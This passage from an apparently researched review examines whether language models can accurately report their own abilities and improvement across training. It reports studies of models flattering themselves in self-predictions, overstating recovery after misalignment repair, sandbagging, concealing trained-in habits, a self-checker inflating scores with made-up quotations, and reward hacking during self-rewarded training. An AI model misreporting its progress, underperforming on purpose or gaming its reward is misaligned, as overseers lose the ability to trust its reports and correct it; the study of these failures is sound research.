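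Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge have equally mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each learned to predict the other as accurately as itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But the other models came from different families, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

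### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

Developers are more likely to ask a model about its general tendencies than about details such as the second character of its reply. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict these tendencies, using nine evaluations of behaviour, including giving in to pushback, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each evaluation covered many situations. For pushback, each situation was an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. The model then had to predict these rates. They also asked it to predict the same rates for "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour.

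The table gives the average correlation between predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Showing a model the questions improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. Giving a model a record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' predictions about themselves draw on a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants.

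Only one of the nine evaluations measured capability. In that evaluation, the models mostly found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, which left little room for a model to show special self-knowledge. A model could have done well just by knowing which subjects models generally find hard, yet the models' descriptions of their own strengths had a correlation of only 0.06 with their results, rising to 0.43 when they saw the questions. The average score of the other models predicted those results far better, with a correlation of 0.83.

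Models made more flattering predictions when the question used the word "you". They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they predicted higher scores for themselves on the capability evaluation. A constant flattering bias would cancel out when an earlier self-estimate is subtracted from a later one, but it could still distort the answer when someone asks a model directly whether it has improved.

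Training the models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict it only for the type of question used in the training. The training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it, much as in Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

More capable models were not detectably better at judging their own ability. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the self-descriptions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had correlations only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models. The uncertainty range was −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest gain is possible.

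*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) did find a gain, using a game that requires no self-description. Models could answer a question themselves or leave it to a teammate whose record they had seen. A model that can detect its own confidence should pass on the questions it would get wrong. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length, Ackerman found that many models did this to some extent, and newer ones more than older ones. The effect was weak, with correlations of at most 0.3. The two findings can both be true, because the game only requires a model to judge the current question, whereas a self-description has to summarise its behaviour across many situations. The progress also doesn't carry over reliably to longer work, since newer models often predict their success as agents no better than older ones.

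### A benchmark for self-modelling

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) combines many such questions in one benchmark. Its nine tasks include predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, identifying the part of a prompt that most influences it, and estimating how often its code would use a certain feature. The correct answers come from running the same model several times and recording what it does.

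Raw scores on such tasks can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based on the model's overall pattern but not on the individual question. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the rule by 0.147 on average. That is better than it looks on a scale that nominally runs to 1, because a rule that scores 0.95 leaves only 0.05 to gain. Still, the models missed much of the possible gain.

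The task closest to this subject asks a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly. The score is 1 minus the squared error, and the simple rule always predicts the model's average accuracy. Since accuracy lies between 0 and 1, the rule's average squared error can't exceed 0.25, so it scores at least 0.75. In a check of different prompt wordings, six frontier models averaged 0.789 with the standard wording. They therefore beat the rule by at most 0.04, even though this wording showed them the correct answer and they only had to predict whether they would give it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 60% chance of matching the answer key, then failed to match it in all five attempts.

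Zeng and colleagues trained three models with reinforcement learning on questions of this kind, drawn from about 100 other datasets, which raised each model's overall score. Training on one task often helped with others, which ordinary fine-tuning didn't reliably achieve. But the gains didn't consistently depend on a model predicting its own behaviour. When trained models predicted each other, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. When Qwen was paired with GPT-OSS-20B, each model had an advantage in predicting itself on the one task tested. A model's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own.

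## Can a model tell how further training has changed it?

A checkpoint has no memory of its predecessor, so it has very little evidence about whether the latest round of training helped. Its training text discusses language models, but only older ones, because people wrote that text before this model existed. Blandfort and Pawar point out that neither pretraining nor preference tuning rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

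They also suggest why a success rate is harder to report than a property of a single reply. The network computes the property while producing the reply, but no single pass through the network computes a success rate over thousands of questions. On this view, a model can report its success rate only if it has learned the figure as a fact, as it might learn a city's population.

A developer could teach the model that figure by training it on its own test results but, as in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, the training would also change the model and could put the figure out of date. This may not matter when the changes are small. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how they had behaved before the training, and found that updating the correct answers as the models changed made no significant difference. But if training greatly raises a model's ability, a description of the earlier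 model would miss the improvement.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

Models can still describe some of the habits they learn in further training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without describing the habit. They then asked the models about themselves, with no examples in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* quotes one exchange in which a model, asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, answered "Risk-seeking".

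The same paper describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions by weighing several attributes, as a buyer might weigh the price of a flat against its size. They chose the numerical weights at random. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about AI assistants, so they must have drawn on something that fine-tuning had left in them.

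A tiny change to a model can make such reports possible. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced the effect with the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, a set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original ones unchanged. A single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal activity, had the same effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues also got models to recognise their own risk-seeking by training only a steering vector.

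*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes Wang's result as a sign that introspection is partly responsible for the model's self-description. But a simpler explanation is that a vector pushing the network towards risk would make both risky choices and the word "risky" in a self-description more likely, so the description would be accurate whether or not the model examined itself.

If the simpler explanation is right, it gives little reason to expect accurate reports of improvement. A theme like risk-seeking can appear in both a model's choices and its descriptions of itself, but skill has no such theme. A model that has got better at algebra may write answers much like its old ones, except that more are right.

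### Self-ratings before and after a repair

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) is the closest existing test. It follows models through two rounds of fine-tuning, though it measures harmfulness and not skill. It relies on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then repaired each harmful model by fine-tuning it again on correct answers or secure code. With the three originals, this gave them 15 models.

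To measure harm, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts and collected ten answers to each. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers used only the score of the most harmful answer to each prompt. For the self-ratings, they asked each model whether it was harmless or harmful in four ways: by choosing one of the two words, giving a number from 0 to 10, saying how well statements described it, and answering in one language if harmless and another if harmful. These questions included no examples of the model's behaviour. The researchers averaged the four results and put both the harm scores and the self-ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

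Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harm was 0.79. This correlation is between levels of harm rather than changes in it, and the wide gap between the harmless original models and the harmful ones could account for much of it. Nobody asked the models whether they had changed, so any self-reported change has to be calculated by subtracting one rating from another. The first round of fine-tuning raised both measured and self-rated harm in all six cases, but the results of the repairs were more mixed.

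| Model | Fine-tuning data | Measured harm, before and after repair | Self-rated harm, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Trivia | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Trivia | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Trivia | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.59 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Code | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Code | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.27 → 0.31 |

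On average, the trivia models' self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14 after the repairs, while their measured harm fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The full-size model's self-rating fell by almost exactly as much as its measured harm. The two smaller models rated themselves far less harmful after repairs that did little to reduce their measured harm.

The code models' average self-ratings match their measured harm much better because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On average, self-rated harm fell from 0.36 to 0.23 and measured harm fell from 0.39 to 0.24. The full-size model's self-rating fell about twice as far as its measured harm. GPT-4.1 mini rated itself slightly more harmful after a repair that had made it clearly less harmful. The nano model's measured harm didn't change reliably.

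### Did the models overstate their recovery?

The two measures use different scales, so a fall of 0.48 on one isn't necessarily larger than a fall of 0.28 on the other, and the trivia results may only look like exaggerated reports of recovery. One measure comes from a judge's scoring guide, and the other is an average over four kinds of question that gave quite different results. For example, the harmful trivia models gave themselves their worst ratings when choosing between two words and their mildest when picking a number.

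Different units can't explain everything, though. After its repair, the nano trivia model had a measured harm of 0.60, the same as the mini trivia model before its repair, but nano rated itself 0.17 and mini rated itself 0.59. Both ratings are on the same scale, and the two models had used it similarly when both were harmful. Either the repair changed how nano used the scale, as happens with response shift in people, or nano's rating left out much of the harm that remained.

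A third possibility is that nano had recovered more than the measurement shows, because only the worst of ten answers counted. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time before repair and 10% of the time afterwards. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten falls only from 99% to 65%, so an accurate self-rating of the model's typical behaviour would fall much further than the measured score. Vaugrante and colleagues analysed only the worst answers, so their results can't distinguish real recovery from overstated recovery.

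A follow-up study still gives reasons to doubt the self-ratings. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. They scored harm from a single answer and from the worst of ten, and the worst-of-ten score was higher for every model. This supports the concern about the earlier measurement, but they didn't repeat the repairs, so it's still unclear how far the trivia models had recovered.

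They also gave each model descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. The models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of cases. In the worst-of-ten test, they gave harmful answers to between 87% and 93% of the questions. The models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time, although they gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

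The same split appeared when a model was shown one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and had to pick the one it was more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer in 99% of cases where that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code model did so in only 14% of such cases, though it picked its own answer in 97% of cases where that answer was harmless. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker pattern.

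However, the three models that called themselves aligned still rated their own misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Comparing each model's rating with the original's would therefore have shown a change for the worse in all six models, while asking them to choose between two descriptions would have missed it in three. A developer who asks only one kind of question could get the wrong answer because of its format.

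Self-ratings can also change without any change in behaviour. In another experiment, Weckauff and colleagues first trained models to claim that they were conscious and then trained them on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the advice alone, but gave harmful answers about equally often. A preliminary analysis of the networks' internal activity is consistent with this result. In every model, the patterns associated with harmful behaviour were almost unrelated to those associated with harmful self-descriptions.

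Weckauff and colleagues explain why the models admit to being harmful with a theory that fine-tuning selects a character for the model to play. Training on harmful advice makes a malicious character more likely, and such a character would call itself malicious without the model needing to inspect itself. This could also explain the trivia results, if the repair restored the character of a harmless assistant more completely than it removed the harmful answers. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on answers in an expert's style might take on an expert's character and rate itself highly, whether or not its answers had become more accurate.

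### Training a model to describe its changes

If fine-tuning leaves a model with information it rarely reports when asked, further training might teach the model to report it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this by creating thousands of variants of the same model. Each variant had learned to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code.

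The researchers knew each variant's topic, so they could train one adapter to make all the variants name their topics. With $M_i$ for a variant, $y_i$ for its topic, $q$ for the question "What topic were you trained on?" and $A$ for the adapter, the training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q),$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the variant with the adapter attached. In words, it makes the correct topic as likely an answer as possible, averaged over the variants. The adapter remains the same while the variants change, so it can succeed only by responding to what fine-tuning has done to each one.

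They trained the adapter on 4,660 variants and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored the answers for Qwen3-4B from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the real topic. Without the adapter, the average score was 1.21, and asking the model 20 questions raised it only to 1.38. With the adapter, it was 4.76. An outsider who knew the secret code and asked 20 questions did about as well, so the adapter's advantage was that it could find the topic without the code.

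This partly makes up for a checkpoint's lack of memory. Every variant started from the same model, so the adapter could learn to recognize changes from that model. But it learned to recognize only one kind of change. When the variants had instead learned about a news event, the topic adapter scored 1.25, while an adapter trained on news scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret codes, and it failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models.

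*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a wider range of behaviour, including harmful role-play, odd verbal habits and simple decision rules. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described what they had learned less than 10% of the time. With one, the rate on behaviour that was not in the adapter's training data increased with model size, from 38% for the smallest model to 77% for the largest (14 billion parameters). Much smaller adapters also had a substantial effect, which suggests that the information was already in the models and that a small change was enough for them to report it.

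The adapter worked even on models trained not to disclose their habits. On a benchmark of 56 models with hidden and worrying habits, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. But when Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models without any of the habits from the adapter's training, it tended to report those habits anyway, especially on the original model before any fine-tuning.

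One of their tests comes close to testing whether models can report their own ability. It used two models that another team had trained to sandbag, meaning to do worse on tests than they could. With the adapter attached, 33% of these models' responses mentioned sandbagging, compared with 16% for comparable models that didn't sandbag. The reports therefore contained some information about performance, but a single report would be weak evidence. If reports of improvement had a similar rate of false alarms, models would often report improvement after training that had done nothing.

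Researchers could train an adapter on measured gains and losses in accuracy, in place of topics and habits. Neither of these studies did so.

### Estimating progress from successes and failures

A system can also track its progress by keeping a record of its results, without reading any traces in its parameters. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *MAGELLAN*, to help an agent decide what to practise. The agent acts in a small text-based world where it can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. It learns by reinforcement, and MAGELLAN guides it in five steps.

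1. The agent attempts a goal, such as growing a plant, and MAGELLAN stores the goal and whether the attempt succeeded.
2. An estimator reads the description of a goal and outputs the agent's probability of achieving it. The estimator is a separately trained copy of the agent's language model with a small network on top.
3. Training on the stored results moves the estimates up after successes and down after failures. Goals with similar descriptions share information, so practice at growing one plant also changes the estimates for others.
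4. MAGELLAN saves earlier versions of the estimator. To find the learning progress on a goal, it runs the current version and an older one and compares their answers.
5. The agent then practises the goals with the most learning progress more often, while still choosing some at random.

Writing $C_t(g)$ for the current estimate for goal $g$ and $C_{t-N}(g)$ for the estimate from $N$ updates earlier, learning progress is

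$$LP(g) = |C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|.$$

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a goal whose estimated success rate has risen from 30% to 55% gets the same value, 0.25, as one whose rate has fallen from 55% to 30%. This is useful for choosing what to practise, because a skill the agent is losing also needs attention, but reporting improvement would require keeping the sign.

Gaven and colleagues checked MAGELLAN's estimates on goals the agent had never practised. On average, the estimated success rate differed from the measured one by 0.11. A simpler method, which tracks each goal separately and assumes zero for new ones, was off by 0.53. Another method, which relied on human experts to sort the goals into groups, was off by 0.09. MAGELLAN's error was 0.01 for picking up objects but 0.30 for raising carnivores, the hardest kind of goal.

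These figures describe errors in the estimated level, and the error in the estimated change could be smaller or larger. The estimator is also learning, so the formula can show progress when the agent hasn't improved. For example, if the agent could always do a task but the estimator first gave it a 20% chance of success and later corrected this to 90%, the formula would show a large gain.

Still, the estimates were good enough to guide practice. In 500,000 attempts, the agent with MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of goal, including raising carnivores. No other method did this without groups defined by experts. The agent was small, with 248 million parameters, and the world was simple, so it's unclear how well the method would work for a large model learning many skills at once.

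MAGELLAN is a trained estimator, and the agent never reports its own progress. The estimator doesn't need privileged access, since an outsider with the same record of goals and results could train a similar one. It is useful here because it saves its earlier estimate, which can then be compared with the present one.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have asked successive checkpoints from one training run to rank or rate their own ability, then compared the answers with their scores on a held-out test. Vaugrante and colleagues come closest, but they measured harm rather than ability, and their models went through only two rounds of fine-tuning.

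Other studies include parts of this experiment. *KnowRL* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to recognise which questions they could answer. Training ran for up to 30 rounds, with a checkpoint saved and tested every five rounds. The experiment needs a series of checkpoints like this, but these tests concern what each checkpoint can answer, not whether it has improved on the previous one.

Even with the right question, the comparison would need a reliable measure of the real change. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, followed Qwen3-8B through three rounds of training on its own answers and ran an unchanged copy through the same tests. When the unchanged copy had one attempt at each problem, it too seemed to gain some abilities and lose others, largely because of how the software grouped the questions for processing. Without such a control, an experimenter could mark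 a checkpoint wrong for correctly reporting that it hadn't changed.

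## When a model trains on its own answers, does rising confidence mean rising accuracy?

Nobody seems to have asked successive checkpoints about their own progress, but some training methods produce similar data. They use the model's own judgement of its answers as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the average reward serves as a running report of progress. Researchers can plot it beside test scores from the same run. Often both rise together for a while, and then the reward keeps rising while the test scores fall.

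Developers use these methods because reinforcement learning ordinarily needs correct answers, and for hard problems these can be expensive or unavailable.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common answer. Each training step works like this:

1. The model answers each question in a small batch many times. In most of their experiments it gave 32 answers to each of 16 questions.
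2. A program extracts the final answers and counts them.
3. The most common answer becomes the label for that question.
4. Each sampled answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training makes answers that scored above the question's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The reward therefore measures output consistency, not accuracy. Suppose the question is what percentage of a price remains after a 20% rise followed by a 20% cut. The right answer is 96, but 100 is a tempting mistake. The table shows three possible sets of five samples.

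| Five sampled answers | Label | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 96, 96 | 100 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 96, 96, 96, 96, 96 | 96 | 1.0 | 100% |

In the first row, the wrong answers score 0.4 above the average and the right ones 0.6 below it, so training on this question makes the mistake more common. Once all five samples are 100, as in the second row, they all earn full reward. No answer is above or below the average, so the question no longer affects training, and the mistake stays unless training on other questions removes it. A model that had learned the right answer would earn the same reward.

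*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder benchmarks.

### When the reward and the test scores diverge

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of maths problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. At first the method worked about as well as training on the correct answers, and at its peak the model was roughly twice as accurate as at the start. On the hardest collection, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving.

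The self-assigned reward jumped at almost the same moment as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Its samples then always agreed, and the reward depends only on agreement. To a developer watching only the reward, the model would have seemed to be improving faster than at any other point in the run. The jump was abrupt enough to serve as a warning in this case, but a slower drift towards agreement might look like ordinary learning.

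The reward can also exaggerate a real improvement. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems of a 2024 mathematics competition and measured its accuracy on those same problems. Majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 62.7%. Yet agreement among the samples rose much faster with voting than with correct answers and soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Rising agreement correctly indicated that accuracy had improved, but it was a very poor guide to how much.

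The same pattern appears with rewards other than majority voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and only the timing differed. The researchers attribute this to sharpening, in which training strengthens the preferences a model already has. Sharpening removes occasional mistakes on questions where the model's favourite answer is right, but it also removes occasional right answers where the favourite is wrong.

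A model's performance can also collapse when the reward comes from outside the model. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a program graded the code that Qwen2.5-7B wrote for competitive programming problems. In one long run, the share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. In shorter runs of 20 steps, the share ended an average of about 17 percentage points below its peak. The reward fell with performance, so the developer could see the decline. A model that assumed training had helped would have been right at step 50 but wrong at step 200.

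### Rewarding confidence directly

Instead of counting votes, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded confidence itself. Their measure, self-certainty, depends on how unevenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

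Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the answer and $|o|$ is its length in tokens. $U$ is the distribution that gives every token the same probability, and $p$ is the model's distribution at each point in the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are. The score is zero when $p$ equals $U$ and high when $p$ puts most of the probability on a few tokens.

In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained a model directly to maximize this measure of its certainty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because the model could become more certain without solving more problems.

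Their main method, INTUITOR, was more stable because it uses self-certainty only to compare answers to the same question. The model writes several answers, and each gets a weight of

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)},$$

where $u_i$ is the answer's self-certainty and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the answers to that question. If three answers score 20, 21 and 22, they get the same weights as answers that score 25, 26 and 27. Becoming equally more certain about everything therefore earns nothing, and only the differences between answers affect training.

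With this method, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on correct answers. The model also became more confident overall, so confidence and accuracy rose together in this case. Its self-certainty separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than that of the model trained on correct answers.

However, a 7-billion-parameter model broke down at the start of training with the original settings, so Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers. A Llama model without instruction training stayed near zero accuracy on maths. He and colleagues' results also suggest that comparing answers may only postpone the collapse, since every internal reward they tested eventually failed.

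Studies conflict on whether the source of the reward should change along with the model. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. A scorer that changed with the model prevented this. Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that training was more stable when the majority answers came from a fixed copy of the original model. The results probably differ because a fixed scorer rates any text the model writes, so the model can search for text that the scorer overrates. A fixed list of answers doesn't allow this, since the model earns the reward only by giving the listed answer.

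### More confident but no more accurate

Confidence can also rise when training doesn't reward it. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, right or wrong. They repeated this for five rounds and tested each version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%, so the model had neither gained nor lost much knowledge. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, with AUROC going from 0.711 to 0.704. The original model's average confidence was 96.3%, far above its accuracy, so the researchers corrected for this before measuring the change in overall confidence. They used a temperature, a number that divides the model's scores for the options before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities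 more even. They chose one that roughly matched the original model's confidence to its accuracy, then applied the same temperature to the model after five rounds. Its average confidence was now 4.9 points higher than its accuracy.

An accuracy benchmark can't detect rising confidence because it records only which option a model chooses. Suppose a model gives three options 60%, 20% and 20%, and after training gives them 82%, 9% and 9%. It still chooses the same option, so it gets the same score. If this happened on every question, its average confidence would rise by 22 percentage points while its accuracy stayed the same. Even the ordinary calibration error barely changed in Sumit and colleagues' model, because its confidence started at 96.3% and had little room to rise.

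The change could still harm users. On the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so someone who trusted only those answers would have accepted more mistakes. AUROC barely showed this because it gives equal weight to every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one, including those where the model was unsure of both.

Other versions of the training moved confidence in the opposite direction, with almost no difference in accuracy.

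| Training procedure | Accuracy after five rounds | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, using each answer twice per round | 56.7% | +4.9 points |
| Using each answer once per round | 56.9% | −1.7 points |
| Giving less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently | 56.5% | −13.2 points |
| Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers | 56.9% | −19.0 points |

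A developer who measured improvement by average confidence would wrongly conclude that the first model had gained about four points and the last had lost about nineteen. The two conclusions would differ because of the training procedure.

In principle, training a model on its own answers needn't make it more confident. If the answers are exact samples from the model's distribution $p_\theta$, the expected push on its parameters $\theta$ is zero:

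$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Training on an answer $y$ pushes the model to make that answer more likely, but these pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard procedure upset this balance by training on each answer twice and by leaving the least likely tokens out of the sampling. When the researchers removed both features, the spread of the model's probabilities on its own answers stayed roughly constant, though they ran this version only once.

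Sumit and colleagues could also correct most of the drift without knowing any right answers, by choosing a new temperature each round to keep the average entropy at its original level. This was reasonable because accuracy had not changed. If the model had really improved, the same correction would have removed the rise in confidence that should come with improvement. They did not test this case, since their loop gave the model nothing new to learn from.

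### When the model's own checker declines

A model can also score its own reasoning. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether other models' answers met a list of criteria. For each criterion, the judge wrote out its reasoning and answered yes or no. A copy of the model then checked the judge's work and scored it from 0 to 4, and this score served as the reward. The copy received the judge's new parameters after every training step, so the two changed together.

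The researchers tested the checker's reliability by comparing its scores with the scores that correct labels implied. They used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with labels from doctors, and a set of difficult criteria that people had labelled. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
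| Checker's scores exactly right, difficult criteria | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Judge's accuracy, HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Checker's scores exactly right, HealthBench | 28.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% |

On HealthBench, the judge and its checker improved and then declined together. On the difficult criteria, the judge's accuracy kept rising while the checker declined. But that late gain was narrow, because the judge was getting worse on the other tests, including one that covered the full list of criteria for the same questions. The larger Qwen3.6-27B lost much less after its peak.

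The checker's mistakes also shifted toward scores that were too high. Late in training, it often gave mediocre reasoning a 3 or 4 and sometimes made up quotations to justify a high score. This is a serious problem for any system that has to detect its own decline, because the same training can damage both the skill and the ability to check it.

An early version of the experiment failed for a simpler reason. Like the judge, the checker answered yes or no, and its reward was the share of yes answers. Because the two roles shared their parameters, training the judge to say yes more often made the checker say yes more often too. Between steps 10 and 100, the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 73%. When the checker instead gave scores from 0 to 4, the reward rose less, from 0.48 to 0.66, but accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

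### When internal signals track real gains

Majority voting often works even though many of its labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. Each question pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and training follows the sum of these pushes. With 64 or more questions in a batch, a question's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The wrong label in the price example would therefore have had little effect by itself, even on that question.

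What matters is whether the errors push in the same direction. Correct labels partly do, because they reward skills that help with many problems. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out. In a large batch of $B$ questions with a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels, the useful push grows in proportion to $B$ and the stray push in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$. Relative to the useful push, the stray push is then proportional to

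$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon B}}{B} = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{B}},$$

so a batch four times as large halves it.

In all five models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the expected training update from majority voting pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the precision of the measurement. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards didn't change the direction, but reversing the same share by a rule that penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones did. So the proportion of wrong rewards mattered less than whether the errors followed a pattern. Training on correct answers still ended with better results than majority voting.

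Problems can also cause a collapse by influencing one another. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), removing the direction that problems shared prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The risk grew with the number of training problems and with the entropy of the original model. A shared direction can spread a useful method from one problem to another, but it can also spread a tendency to give the same answer to every problem.

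This helps explain why small sets of questions are safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 competition problems, its answers became consistent, the reward approached its maximum and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model reached consistent answers on every problem before it could learn a general shortcut, and that the reward no longer changed the model after that.

Easier questions help too, because the answer the model favors at the start is more often right. Training on the easiest third of the DAPO problems greatly delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached about the same level as training with correct answers on the whole collection. The researchers could identify these problems without using the correct answers, by choosing those on which the original model's samples agreed most. He and colleagues also found steady improvement without a similar collapse when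 a model checked its answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. The reward then depended on a test of the answer, so greater confidence alone couldn't raise it.

For most of these methods, a developer still needs some correct answers to know when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. The model was then close to its best on every other test. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues used 100 human-checked examples. If they had used only accuracy on these examples, they would have stopped at step 180, after performance elsewhere had declined. They found a better stopping point, step 130, by also measuring how far the checker's scores were from the correct ones.

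## Can a model tell whether its revised answer is better?

A revised answer should be easier for a model to judge than a round of training, because both drafts are usually in its context.

### The cycle of drafting and rewriting

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the full cycle, including when it stops:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes feedback on the draft. Good feedback names a specific fault and a way to fix it, such as replacing a slow loop with a formula.
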